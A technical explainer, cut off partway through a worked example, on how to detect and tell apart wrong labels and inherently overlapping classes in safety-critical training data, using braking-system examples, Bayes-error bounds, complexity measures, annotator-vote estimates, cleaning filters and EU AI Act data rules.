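# Detecting contradictory and inseparable labels in safety-critical training sets

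## What makes training labels contradictory or inseparable?

A labelled training set is a collection of examples from which a program, called a classifier, learns to sort new cases into categories. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, with a label that names its category. The individual measurements that make up an input are its features. People called annotators assign many of the labels; others come from sensors, other programs, or later events such as a confirmed diagnosis. Engineers train the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until the labels it returns match those in the training set as closely as possible, a procedure called supervised learning.

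The simplest theory of supervised learning assumes that every recorded label is correct and that the input is enough to determine the label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) begins with this case, in which a source draws an input at random and attaches the label that a fixed, true function assigns to it. A real training set can break either assumption, and in both cases records that look alike carry different labels. The remedies differ, however. A wrong label needs correcting, but an input that leaves out the deciding fact needs another measurement, and correcting labels there only hides the problem.

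### A thousand braking records

An automatic braking system might be trained to choose between "brake" and "do not brake" using only two features, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. If 1,000 training records have the same speed and distance, but 700 are labelled "brake" and 300 "do not brake", the records have *contradictory labels*. Labels are contradictory when they differ between records whose inputs are the same, or the same for practical purposes, such as distances of 20.00 and 20.01 metres from a sensor accurate to ten centimetres.

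A classifier that uses only distance and speed receives the same input for all 1,000 records. It matches 700 labels if it always outputs "brake" and 300 if it always outputs "do not brake". Randomising does not improve on 700, because a classifier that outputs "brake" with probability $q$ matches an expected share of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is largest when $q = 1$. Any classifier limited to these two inputs can therefore match at most 70% of the labels in expectation, whatever its size or design.

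The general form of this ceiling uses the *posterior probability* of a label, $P(Y=k \mid X=x)$, which is the probability that the label is $k$ given that the input is $x$. Here the counts put the posterior of "brake" at about 0.7. No classifier makes fewer errors than one that always picks the label with the highest posterior, and the error rate of that ideal classifier is the *Bayes error*:

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\,1 - \max_k P(Y=k \mid X)\,\right]$$

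For the 1,000 records, the term in brackets is 0.3, but the Bayes error of the whole system could still be tiny. If one input in a hundred looks like this one and the rest are clear-cut, the Bayes error is 0.003.

*Class overlap* is a region of the input space where more than one class has a substantial posterior probability. The threshold for "substantial" is a matter of convention. *Inseparable labels* are labels that no function of the recorded inputs can predict reliably, however much data engineers collect. The braking labels are inseparable given distance and speed if the 700-to-300 split reflects the true posterior rather than chance in a small sample.

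Collecting more records would make the estimate that 70% of such records are labeled "brake" more precise, but it would not raise the ceiling. The standard error of the estimated proportion is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / n}$, or about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 records and 0.14 with 100,000. Researchers call the uncertainty that shrinks with more records *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. The uncertainty that remains when the inputs are fixed and the number of examples grows without limit is *aleatoric uncertainty*. *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Hagos and Lundström, 2025) follows common usage in describing aleatoric uncertainty as inherent to the data and irreducible. However, it is irreducible only for a given set of features, since adding a sensor can make it learnable.

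### Where wrong labels come in

Nothing so far depends on whether any of the 1,000 labels is wrong. *Label noise* means recorded labels that differ from the label a correct process would have given, and it needs a second quantity, the correct label, which the training set does not contain. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise*, illustrate the gap with cancer diagnosis: a patient has cancer or does not, biomarkers depend on which, and the training labels are diagnoses that doctors sometimes get wrong. They write $m^*_i(x)$ for the posterior of the true label $i$ and $\eta_{ik}(x)$ for the probability that a true label $i$ ends up recorded as $k$. The posterior of the recorded label is then

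$$m_k(x) = \sum_i \eta_{ik}(x)\, m^*_i(x)$$

The braking figure of 0.7 could arise in different ways. "Brake" could always be right, with 30% of the labels flipped, or it could be right in 70% of cases, with no labels flipped. It could also be right in 90% of cases, with a quarter of all labels flipped, since $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7$. Oyen and colleagues state as a known result that label noise cannot in general be distinguished from class overlap without further assumptions.

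The difference matters on the road. A classifier that always brakes scores 70% against the recorded labels in both cases, but it makes no errors if "brake" is always right and is wrong three times in ten if no label was flipped.

Random label flips are fairly harmless, at least for choosing between classifiers. Suppose every label in a two-class problem flips with the same probability $\eta$, whatever the input. A classifier whose true error rate is $R$ then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate $R(1-\eta) + (1-R)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$. With $\eta = 0.3$, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels and one that errs 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. The better classifier has the lower disagreement rate as long as $\eta$ is below one half, so learning by minimising disagreement still works under this kind of noise, given enough examples, as Diochnos shows.

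Real labeling errors probably aren't spread evenly. Annotators make mistakes on hard cases, such as blurry images or conflicting biomarkers. Oyen and colleagues derive that when label flips are spread evenly over inputs and classes, an ideal classifier for $c$ classes withstands wrong labels up to a tipping point of $(c-1)/c$, or 90% for ten classes. The tipping point can fall to 50% when each class flips to one particular other class. In their experiments on artificial data, only 10% or 20% noise cut accuracy markedly when the flips were placed where they could create a false boundary between classes. The percentage of wrong labels in a training set is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do unless we also know where they are.

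### Five ways to get the same conflict

Authors list different causes. Diochnos names human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines, sensor failures and deliberate manipulation. Frénay and Kaban, in an introduction to the subject, name insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors. For the braking records, it helps to sort the causes by whether they produce wrong labels.

| Cause | How it could split the braking labels | Are labels wrong? |
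|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator presses the wrong key, or an import script swaps two codes | Yes |
| Unclear instructions | The guideline leaves open whether easing off the accelerator counts as braking | Undecided until someone settles the rule |
| Differing but defensible judgement | One annotator wants a wide safety margin and another accepts a narrower one | No |
| Chance in the outcome | The label records whether a collision followed, and that turned on what the driver ahead did next | No |
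| Missing feature | Annotators watched video and could see the state of the road; the records hold only distance and speed | No |

Researchers call the third row *human label variation*, which means that annotators disagree but each label can be justified. A *missing feature* is information that helps decide the label but is absent from the recorded input. Whether something counts as a missing feature or as chance depends on what the equipment records. For example, some of the other driver's behaviour that looks random would no longer look random if the system recorded that car's brake lights.

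"Insufficient information" in Frénay and Kaban's list can apply to either the annotators or the classifier. If the annotators saw only distance and speed, some of their labels are guesses, and the wrong guesses are label noise. If they saw the video and the classifier does not, every label may be correct while the classifier still can't reproduce them. An engineer who knows only the finished table cannot tell which happened. A record of what the annotators saw would help, and keeping one takes almost no effort.

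*Relabelling*, in which a person or a model assigns a new label to an existing example, suits the slip but can do damage in the last row. Changing all 300 minority labels there to "brake" would make the table consistent and raise measured accuracy on it from 70% to 100% without changing how the car behaves.

Hagos and Lundström count an image as showing class overlap when annotators have given it two or more distinct labels. By that definition, 56.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 annotators per image, show overlap, compared with 15.8% in ImageNet-ReaL, which has five annotators per image. They attribute this disagreement to ambiguous images rather than labelling error. That is too generous when a single dissenting vote is enough to count as overlap. If each of 50 annotators independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 40% of clear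 images will receive at least one wrong label ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$). The two datasets differ in other ways too, but the number of distinct labels tends to rise with the number of annotators, so the proportion of votes for each label is better evidence of ambiguity.

### Information absent, lost or unused

Sometimes a classifier can't predict a label because no sensor measured the information that determines it. A classifier can also fail when the original recordings contain that information, either because it was lost before reaching the classifier or because the classifier is too simple to use it.

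Processing can easily remove the information that distinguishes two situations. A script that rounds distances to the nearest ten metres turns gaps of 16 and 24 metres into the same number, so different labels that were correct for the original gaps now contradict each other. Dropping a column for road surface because half its entries are blank has a similar effect. Neural networks can also lose information internally. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called an internal representation, and if two situations produce nearly the same list, later layers have almost no information to tell them apart.

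Labels can be inseparable because the classifier is too simple. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps is a curve. A classifier that can draw only straight lines through distance and speed will get some cases near the curve wrong, even though those two inputs contain all the information it needs.

Simple bookkeeping puts these losses side by side. Let $R^*_{\text{raw}}$ be the Bayes error from everything the sensors logged, $R^*_{\text{proc}}$ the Bayes error from the processed input, $R_{\mathcal H}$ the error of the best classifier of the chosen type, and $R(\hat h)$ the error of the classifier that training actually produced. Then

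$$R(\hat h) = R^*_{\text{raw}} + (R^*_{\text{proc}} - R^*_{\text{raw}}) + (R_{\mathcal H} - R^*_{\text{proc}}) + (R(\hat h) - R_{\mathcal H})$$

No bracket can be negative, since processing cannot add information about the label and no classifier beats the Bayes error. The first term is the error due to what nobody recorded, together with any real chance. The first bracket is the error added by processing, the second is the error added by a weak model, and the third is the error added by training on a finite sample. More examples reliably shrink only the third bracket. A model of the wrong type stays wrong however much data it is trained on, so the common statement that epistemic uncertainty goes away with data is slightly imprecise.

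Under the definition given earlier, only labels whose deciding fact is missing from the record are strictly inseparable. Labels can also look inseparable because of processing or a weak model. A stronger model cannot separate the braking records, because all 1,000 inputs are identical when they reach the classifier. Finding out whether processing made them identical requires checking the raw logs.

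### What "safety-critical" adds

A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, point out that certifying such a system means checking that its specification is right and that the product meets it, and that a neural network's specification consists partly of data. The traffic rules are written down, but the rest of the specification is implicit in the examples. They conclude that certifiers must validate the data as a new type of specification. As a specification, the braking records require the system both to brake and not to brake under the same stated conditions, a contradiction that a reviewer would reject in a written document.

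A network can violate a safety property even when its training data contains no examples of the unsafe behaviour. The same researchers studied networks that used 84 input variables to suggest motorway manoeuvres. They first confirmed that the training data contained no sharp moves to the left with another vehicle alongside, the risky behaviour they wanted to exclude. They then trained several networks of different sizes on this data and calculated the largest leftward speed each could suggest in that situation. Among the networks for which the calculation finished, this speed ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and not all of them satisfied the safety property.

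Safety engineers also treat some errors as worse than others. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, include poor label quality among fourteen sources of failure and describe risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation arises) and severity. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, so its standard measures don't reflect that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on label noise, which has largely pursued overall accuracy and neglected settings where some errors need tighter control than others.

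Suppose that at some other distance and speed only 20 of 1,000 records are labelled "brake". A classifier that never brakes there scores 98% but misses every necessary stop. If a missed stop is 100 times as harmful as a needless one, braking minimises expected harm whenever the posterior probability of "brake" exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, so 20 records in 1,000 are enough to reverse the decision. A *label-error detector*, a method that scores or flags training examples whose labels are probably wrong, is most likely to flag these 20 records because their labels disagree with nearly all those around them. Deleting them prevents some needless stops if the labels are mistakes, but removes the only evidence of the danger if they are correct.

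### Requirements in law and in safety cases

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers both inputs and labels for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must have governance practices for annotation and labelling, for assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and for identifying data gaps that prevent compliance. The data sets must be relevant to the system's purpose, representative enough for it and, as far as possible, complete and "free of errors". Recital 67, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, extends this wording to data sets "including the labels". The braking records could arguably contain no errors and still fail the completeness requirement.

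Providers do not have to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies Article 10 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under Annex I. Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to a car's braking system. Motor vehicles are in Section B of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* text, and the amended Article 2, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of the Act's provisions to Section B products, and Article 10 is not one of them. However, implementing rules on AI safety components in vehicles must take Article 10's requirements into account, under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 109* page. Medical devices are in Section A, so Article 10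 will apply directly to high-risk AI in them, unless the Commission limits it where device law already gives equal protection.

Engineers use a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to argue that a system is acceptably safe. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents one for neural networks in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a top-level claim into smaller goals and links them to evidence. Its two goals for data preparation are correct labels and data that covers all operating scenarios. To measure coverage, the paper describes driving scenes by five attributes (weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface), which give 72 combinations. Six sample images cover 8.3% of these. Because the number of combinations grows rapidly as attributes are added, the paper also counts pairs of conditions, and the same six images cover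 32 of 57 pairs.

A training set could meet both goals and still contain the braking conflict. Even if it included every combination of wet and dry roads and every label was correct, the labels would still split 700 to 300 if the classifier's input held only distance and speed. Coverage concerns the scenes engineers collected, so a safety case also needs a goal for what the classifier receives from each scene. Article 10's clause on what the data measure and represent comes closer to requiring such a goal.

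Language models learn partly from *preference labels*, which are annotators' judgements that one response is better than another. Developers train a *reward model* on these labels to score responses, then use its scores to train the language model.

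## How is overlap between classes measured?

The most direct way to find overlap is to search a training set for records with identical inputs and different labels. An engineer groups the records by all the features the classifier will receive and counts the labels in each group. Suppose there are $N$ records in total, and group $g$ holds $n_g$ of them, of which $m_g$ carry the group's commonest label. A classifier that gives each input one fixed label gets at least $n_g - m_g$ of that group wrong, so its error rate on the whole table is at least

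$$\hat R_{\text{dup}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g (n_g - m_g)$$

For the 1,000 braking records, this comes to 300/1,000, or 30%. The grouping has to leave out anything the classifier doesn't receive. Including a timestamp or record number would make every row unique, so the formula would return zero however badly the labels conflict.

Some cleaning methods begin by deleting all examples that have the same feature values but different class labels. Brodley and Friedl (1999) describe one such method, by Gamberger and Lavrač, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*. This step can delete correct labels. Brodley and Friedl note that an analyst who labels pixels usually works from the picture, while the classifier receives a list of numbers for each pixel. They count this as a source of labelling error, but two pixels with the same numbers can have different labels that are both correct, because the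 analyst saw what surrounded each one.

It also helps to know whether two matching rows describe the same event. If two annotators watched the same video clip and disagreed, a feature missing from the table can't explain it, because both saw the same road and traffic. Either someone made a mistake or they judged the scene differently. If the rows describe separate events with the same distance and speed, unrecorded differences between the events could explain the disagreement.

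### Near-duplicates and the choice of distance

Exact matches are rare when sensors record speed to a tenth of a kilometre per hour and distance to a centimetre, so an engineer needs a measure of how far apart two records are and a threshold below which they count as the same. For a single feature, the sensor's accuracy is a sensible threshold. With several features, the engineer also has to decide how to weight them relative to each other, and that choice can create or hide contradictions.

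A change of units alone can make classes appear to overlap. If a dataset records the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and speed in kilometres per hour, ordinary straight-line distance gives a 40-metre difference in gap the same weight as a 40 km/h difference in speed. Converting the gap to kilometres reduces that 40 to 0.04. Two records with the same speed and gaps of 20 and 60 metres then become near-duplicates, and their different labels look like a conflict.

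*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018), a survey of ways to measure the difficulty of a data set, uses the Gower distance, which doesn't depend on the units of the features. It divides each numerical difference by the range of that feature, scores a categorical feature 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and averages the results. Suppose the braking records have three features: distance (with a range of 100 metres), speed and road surface. Two records that differ only in road surface are $(0+0+1)/3 \approx 0.33$ apart. Two that differ only in distance, at 20 and 50 metres, are $0.3/3 = 0.10$ apart.

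For some of their measures, Lorena and colleagues link records less than 0.15 apart. That threshold would correctly separate the wet road from the dry one, but it would link the records at 20 and 50 metres, which are different situations at 50 km/h. If the engineer adds 17 more features on which the records agree, the difference in road surface shrinks to $1/20 = 0.05$, and the wet and dry records are linked too.

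Comparing images pixel by pixel can hide conflicts between their labels, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values. Two nearly identical photographs can therefore measure as far apart. Engineers usually compare embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each image. A network trained to recognise vehicles may produce almost the same embedding for a wet road and a dry one, so their labels appear to contradict each other even though the photographs differ. A network trained on the disputed labels can make the opposite error, producing very different embeddings for two similar images in order to fit their labels. It is safer to search with embeddings from a network that was never trained on these labels, and then have a person look at the original recordings of the matched pairs.

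### Rough sets

Rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, deals with tables in which identical inputs have different labels. It leaves the conflicting records in place and separates what the inputs settle from what they leave open. Take ten braking records in which distance and speed have only two values each:

| Group | Distance | Speed | Labelled "brake" | Labelled "do not brake" |
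|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near | Fast | 3 | 0 |
| B | Near | Slow | 2 | 1 |
| C | Far | Fast | 1 | 1 |
| D | Far | Slow | 0 | 2 |

The *lower approximation* of "brake" is the set of records in groups where every label is "brake", which here means the three records in group A. The *upper approximation* is the set of records in groups with at least one "brake" label, which here means the eight records in A, B and C. The *boundary region* is the set of records in the upper approximation but not the lower. It contains the five records in B and C, whose labels cannot be determined from distance and speed.

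The lower approximation of "do not brake" is the two records in group D. Adding the lower approximations of all the classes and dividing by the number of records gives the share that the inputs classify without conflict, usually written $\gamma$:

$$\gamma = \frac{3 + 2}{10} = 0.5$$

$\gamma$ is a stricter measure than an error rate because a single differing label moves its whole group into the boundary region. A classifier that picks the most common label in each group gets eight of the ten records right, missing one in B and one in C, yet $\gamma$ is 0.5. Among the 1,000 braking records, $\gamma$ would be zero whether the labels split 700 to 300 or 999 to 1. A variant called the variable precision model relaxes this by accepting a group once its majority passes a chosen threshold, such as 95%.

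The share is most useful for comparing sets of features. Suppose the table also recorded road surface, and the two "brake" records in group B came from wet roads while the third record came from a dry one. Those three records would no longer conflict. If both records in group C came from dry roads, they would still conflict, and $\gamma$ would rise to 0.8. But adding a feature can never lower $\gamma$, and even a useless feature can raise it to 1. A serial number would do this, and so would replacing "near" and "far" with distances to the centimetre. A rise in $\gamma$ therefore means little unless the new groups contain several records each, or the rule still works on new data.

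### Complexity measures and what they miss

Each data complexity measure summarises a whole training set in one number. Many of these measures come from work by Ho and Basu. Lorena and colleagues report that Ho and Basu attributed the difficulty of a classification problem to ambiguous classes, sparse data and a complicated boundary between classes. Only class ambiguity is overlap in the sense used here, but most of the measures respond to more than one of these factors.

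*Fisher's discriminant ratio* compares how far apart the classes are on a feature with how spread out each class is. For a feature $f$, the version Lorena and colleagues adopt is

$$r_f = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\mu_j - \mu)^2}{\sum_j \sum_{i \in j}(x_i - \mu_j)^2}, \qquad F1 = \frac{1}{1 + \max_f r_f}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of examples in class $j$, $\mu_j$ is their mean and $\mu$ is the overall mean. If the "brake" records are at 10, 20 and 30 metres and the others at 50, 60 and 70, the top of the fraction is 2,400 and the bottom is 400. The ratio is 6 and $F1$ is 1/7, or about 0.14, where values near 1 mean that no single feature separates the classes.

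The ratio depends on class means, so it can miss a clean separation. A machine might be healthy at a pressure of about 40 and faulty at 10 or 70. If the faults are evenly split, both classes have a mean of 40, the ratio is zero and $F1$ is 1, although two thresholds would separate the classes without error. $F1$ also treats features one at a time, so it can miss a boundary that depends on distance and speed together.

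Another measure, $F2$, takes the range of values that both classes share on each feature, divides it by the feature's full range, and multiplies the results across features. One stray example can stretch a class's range and inflate $F2$. The multiplication also makes $F2$ shrink rapidly as features are added. If the classes share 80% of the range on each of 20 features, $F2$ is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01. Lorena and colleagues warn that such values may not be comparable with those from data sets with fewer features.

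The *leave-one-out nearest-neighbour error*, called $N3$ in the survey, is the share of examples whose closest other example has a different label. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it depends on the choice of distance. It can also be high when the classes do not overlap, if the boundary between them is intricate and there are too few examples to trace it.

A low overall $N3$ can also hide severe overlap in a rare class. At the distance and speed where only 20 of 1,000 records were labelled "brake", about 4% of records would have a nearest neighbour with a different label if neighbours there were effectively picked at random. The figure would be about 98% for the "brake" records and 2% for the rest, so reports on safety-critical systems should give $N3$ for each class.

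### Limits on the Bayes error from nearest neighbours

Unlike the other complexity measures, the nearest-neighbour error has a known mathematical relation to the Bayes error. Cover and Hart (1967) proved this relation for very large samples in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*.

As the sample grows, the nearest neighbour of an input $x$ gets so close that both have practically the same posterior probabilities. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of the less likely label at $x$. The example and its neighbour disagree when one has the likely label and the other the unlikely one, which happens with probability $2r(x)(1 - r(x))$. Averaging over inputs gives

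$$R_{\text{1-NN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[2r(X)(1-r(X))\right], \qquad R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[r(X)\right]$$

Since $r(x)$ is never above one half, $2(1-r(x))$ is at least 1, so the nearest-neighbour error is at least the Bayes error. For the other side, the average of $r(X)^2$ is never smaller than the square of the average of $r(X)$. Putting the two together:

$$R^* \le R_{\text{1-NN}} \le 2R^*(1 - R^*)$$

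Solving the right-hand inequality for $R^*$ turns a measured nearest-neighbour error into a range for the Bayes error:

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2R_{\text{1-NN}}}}{2} \le R^* \le R_{\text{1-NN}}$$

With a nearest-neighbour error of 18%, the square root is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ and the lower limit is 10%. The Bayes error is therefore between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if every input has a 10% chance of having its less likely label. It is 18% if 36% of inputs are equally likely to have either label and the rest have only one possible label. Cover and Hart showed that the nearest-neighbour error alone can't give tighter limits.

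With a finite sample, the upper limit is more reliable than the lower one, because the nearest-neighbour rule is a classifier and no classifier's true error rate is below the Bayes error. The lower limit assumes that each example's nearest neighbour is at practically the same point. When examples are sparse, neighbours are farther away and the measured error is usually too high, so the Bayes error could be below 10% even if the measured error is 18%.

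Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested how much this matters. They were interested in detecting machinery faults from sensor readings, and ran 2,500 simulations per scenario on artificial data with a known Bayes error. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range of five percentage points. Nearest-neighbour methods came closest overall, but needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features. In one scenario with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, a nearest-neighbour version of the lower limit ranged from 5 points above the true Bayes error to almost 10 points below it. Since this "lower limit" can exceed the true error, it is only an estimate, and Wheat and colleagues treat it as one.

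Image data usually has many more than twenty features, so engineers would normally calculate neighbours from an embedding. The limits then apply to the error of the best classifier for the embedding. The upper limit also holds for the original images, because the best classifier for the images does at least as well as the best one for the embedding. The lower limit may be too high for the images, since the embedding may have lost information that they contain.

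### Estimates from several human labels per item

If several people label each item, an estimate of the Bayes error no longer needs neighbours at all. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, start from the definition of the Bayes error as the average probability of the less likely label. If $c_i$ is the share of annotators who put item $i$ in one of two classes, the estimate is

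$$\hat R^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,\, 1 - c_i)$$

If the votes on three images split 50–0, 45–5 and 30–20, the minority shares are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, which average to an estimate of about 17%. The calculation uses no images and no model, so a hospital could in principle run it on doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient data.

Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and grouped its ten categories into two classes. One held shirts, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses, and the other held everything else. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.478%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.079 points. A standard image classifier, ResNet-18, had an error rate of 3.852% when they scored it against labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes. On those figures,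 a better classifier could lower the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

Their results on CIFAR-10 photographs looked impossible at first. A Vision Transformer, another kind of image classifier, had a lower error rate on the original labels than the Bayes error they had estimated from the roughly 50 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. About 3% of the test images have a copy or near-copy in the training set, so they checked whether this had helped the model. Its error stayed below the estimate even on a newly collected test set.

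Ishida and colleagues settled on the explanation that the two sets of labels came from different processes. CIFAR-10's creators found images by searching for a category name, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and then had people remove the mistakes. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten categories. When Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn from those annotators' votes, its error was level with or slightly above the estimate.

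Human disagreement measures how much information people can extract from an input, which may be less than the input contains.

The network recovered the original labels from the same small images that annotators disagreed on, so those images held more information than the votes suggest. Hagos and Lundström found a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10H. They used trained models to list every plausible label for an image, and the length of the list correlated only weakly with the number of different labels people had given (rank correlation between 0.02 and 0.26).

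Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, correct for this with a second source of labels. They sort the items by vote share, then fit probabilities that never decrease along that order and match the original labels as closely as possible. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the estimate to a much more plausible level. The method works if the votes rank the items correctly, even when the percentages are off. Matching average frequencies is not enough. If two equally common classes are perfectly separable, giving every item a probability of 0.5 matches the overall frequency exactly but yields an estimated Bayes error of 50%, when the true error is zero.

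Using few annotators biases the estimate in the other direction. With one label per item, the smaller share is always zero, and so is the estimate. With three labels on an item whose two classes are equally likely, the votes split 2–1 three quarters of the time and are otherwise unanimous, so the item contributes 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias is always downward and that it shrinks quickly as labels are added to items with a clear majority. For CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per image, they bound it at 0.28 percentage points. That bound assumes the Bayes error is no higher than the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error, which is valid only if the votes follow the same distribution as the original labels, and the CIFAR-10H votes do not.

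The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of model. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion. For a model with a 38.2% error rate, a conservative estimator attributed about 39% of the error to irreducible disagreement, and another estimator attributed all of it. The paper recommends reporting a range and using enough annotators to make it as narrow as needed.

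### Noise and overlap in the same figure

All of these methods depend on $m_k(x)$, the posterior of the recorded label, and not on $m^*_k(x)$, the posterior of the true label. If two classes do not overlap but 10% of the labels are flipped at random, two close neighbours have different labels whenever exactly one of them was flipped, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. This is the same 18% as in the Cover–Hart example, and the lower limit of 10% is here the share of wrong labels.

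Researchers even use this property to test estimators. Ushio and colleagues describe a method called FeeBee, which replaces a share $\rho$ of the labels in a two-class data set with coin tosses. The Bayes error of the altered data is

$$R^*_\rho = \frac{\rho}{2} + (1-\rho)R^*$$

and an estimator scores badly if its output fails to follow. With $\rho = 0.2$ and no overlap to begin with, the right answer is 10%. An estimator that ignored the wrong labels would fail the test.

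Votes from several annotators have the same weakness. If each annotator accidentally picks the wrong class for 1% of clear images, the estimate rises by about one percentage point, which would be more than a quarter of the Fashion-MNIST figure. In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues compared ten image data sets. The average share of annotators who agreed with the majority ranged from 65% for injuries to pigs' tails to 95% for CIFAR-10H. They use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often do not separate the causes of disagreement.

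Human review does not always settle whether a label is wrong either. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had an annotator check labels in several image collections, including ObjectNet, whose labels come from how the photographs were taken. The paper cautions that a verdict of "wrong" on an ObjectNet label may partly mean that the object is unrecognisable in the picture.

Cleaning rules based on neighbours also fail to distinguish overlap from wrong labels. *Edited nearest neighbours* removes any example whose label differs from those of at least half its nearest neighbours. *Probabilistic Diagnostic Tests for Degradation Problems in Supervised Learning* (Valencia-Zapata, Gonzalez-Canas and colleagues, 2020) lists this rule as a treatment for both overlap and noisy labels, with greater class imbalance as a possible side effect. The rule would probably delete nearly all of the 20 "brake" records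 among the 1,000, whether their labels are right or wrong.

Wheat and colleagues point out that label noise and overlap can change the Bayes error by the same amount while leaving different patterns in the data. Random labeling mistakes are scattered throughout a class, whereas overlap from imprecise measurements is concentrated at its edges. This difference helps distinguish noise from overlap when mistakes are random, but less so when annotators' mistakes are also concentrated at the edges.

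## How does confident learning find wrong labels?

A classifier trained on most of a data set can check the labels on the rest. If its prediction for a record differs from the recorded label, the label may be wrong. Brodley and Friedl built filters on this idea by splitting the training data into four parts, training classifiers on three, comparing the predictions with the labels in the fourth, and repeating this until they had checked every record. This procedure, called *cross-validation*, matters because a flexible model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones, and its predictions would then match them.

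Brodley and Friedl used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. Their majority filter removes a record when at least two of the three reject its label, and their consensus filter removes it only when all three do. To measure the filters' mistakes, they swapped labels between classes that experts said people confuse. On satellite data for mapping land cover, with a 20% chance of a swap in the affected classes, the majority filter removed 20% of the correct labels and missed 18% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter removed 7% of the correct labels but missed 42% of the wrong ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate when trained on the unfiltered data, 85.0% after the majority filter and 82.8% after the consensus filter. The cleaning method in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) is close to a consensus filter because it flags a label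 when two models both reject it with high confidence.

The filters did much worse on records of bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria. Each record described one day by ten features, such as temperature, wind speed and a drought index. The label was 1 for no fire and 2 to 8 for fires of increasing severity. Before Brodley and Friedl altered any labels, the majority filter removed about 95% of the fire days, keeping an average of 49 out of 972. It kept two of the 51 days in the three most severe classes. Measured accuracy still rose, because classifiers trained on the filtered data nearly always predicted "no fire", which is right on roughly 70% of days. Brodley and Friedl suspected that either the features were inadequate or the labels were too subjective. Inadequate features seem likely, since none of the ten features shows whether anything ignited a fire.

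### From probabilities to suspect labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no prediction with the classifier's probabilities. The method needs only the recorded labels and, for each example $x$, the probability $\hat p_j(x)$ that a model gives to each label $j$. These probabilities must be *out-of-sample*, meaning that the model did not train on $x$.

Confident learning usually gets its out-of-sample predictions from cross-validation, but *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that it doesn't have to. For WebVision, a collection of over a million web images, Northcutt and colleagues used a model that had not been trained on the collection, and found the suspect labels in three minutes on a laptop. Cross-validation takes more computing time because it requires training extra models. In one comparison, that training took about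 23 minutes of GPU time, while the label-swap audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) took 14 seconds.

The method first computes a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that label among the $n_j$ examples that carry it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\text{labelled}\,j}\hat p_j(x)$$

It then estimates the true class of each example. Among the classes that reach their thresholds, it picks the one with the highest probability. If no class does, it leaves the example out. The *confident joint* is a table whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples labelled $i$ whose estimated class is $j$.

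Suppose two classes, A and B, have three examples each. The thresholds are $t_A = (0.9+0.8+0.2)/3 \approx 0.633$ and $t_B = (0.9+0.7+0.35)/3 = 0.65$.

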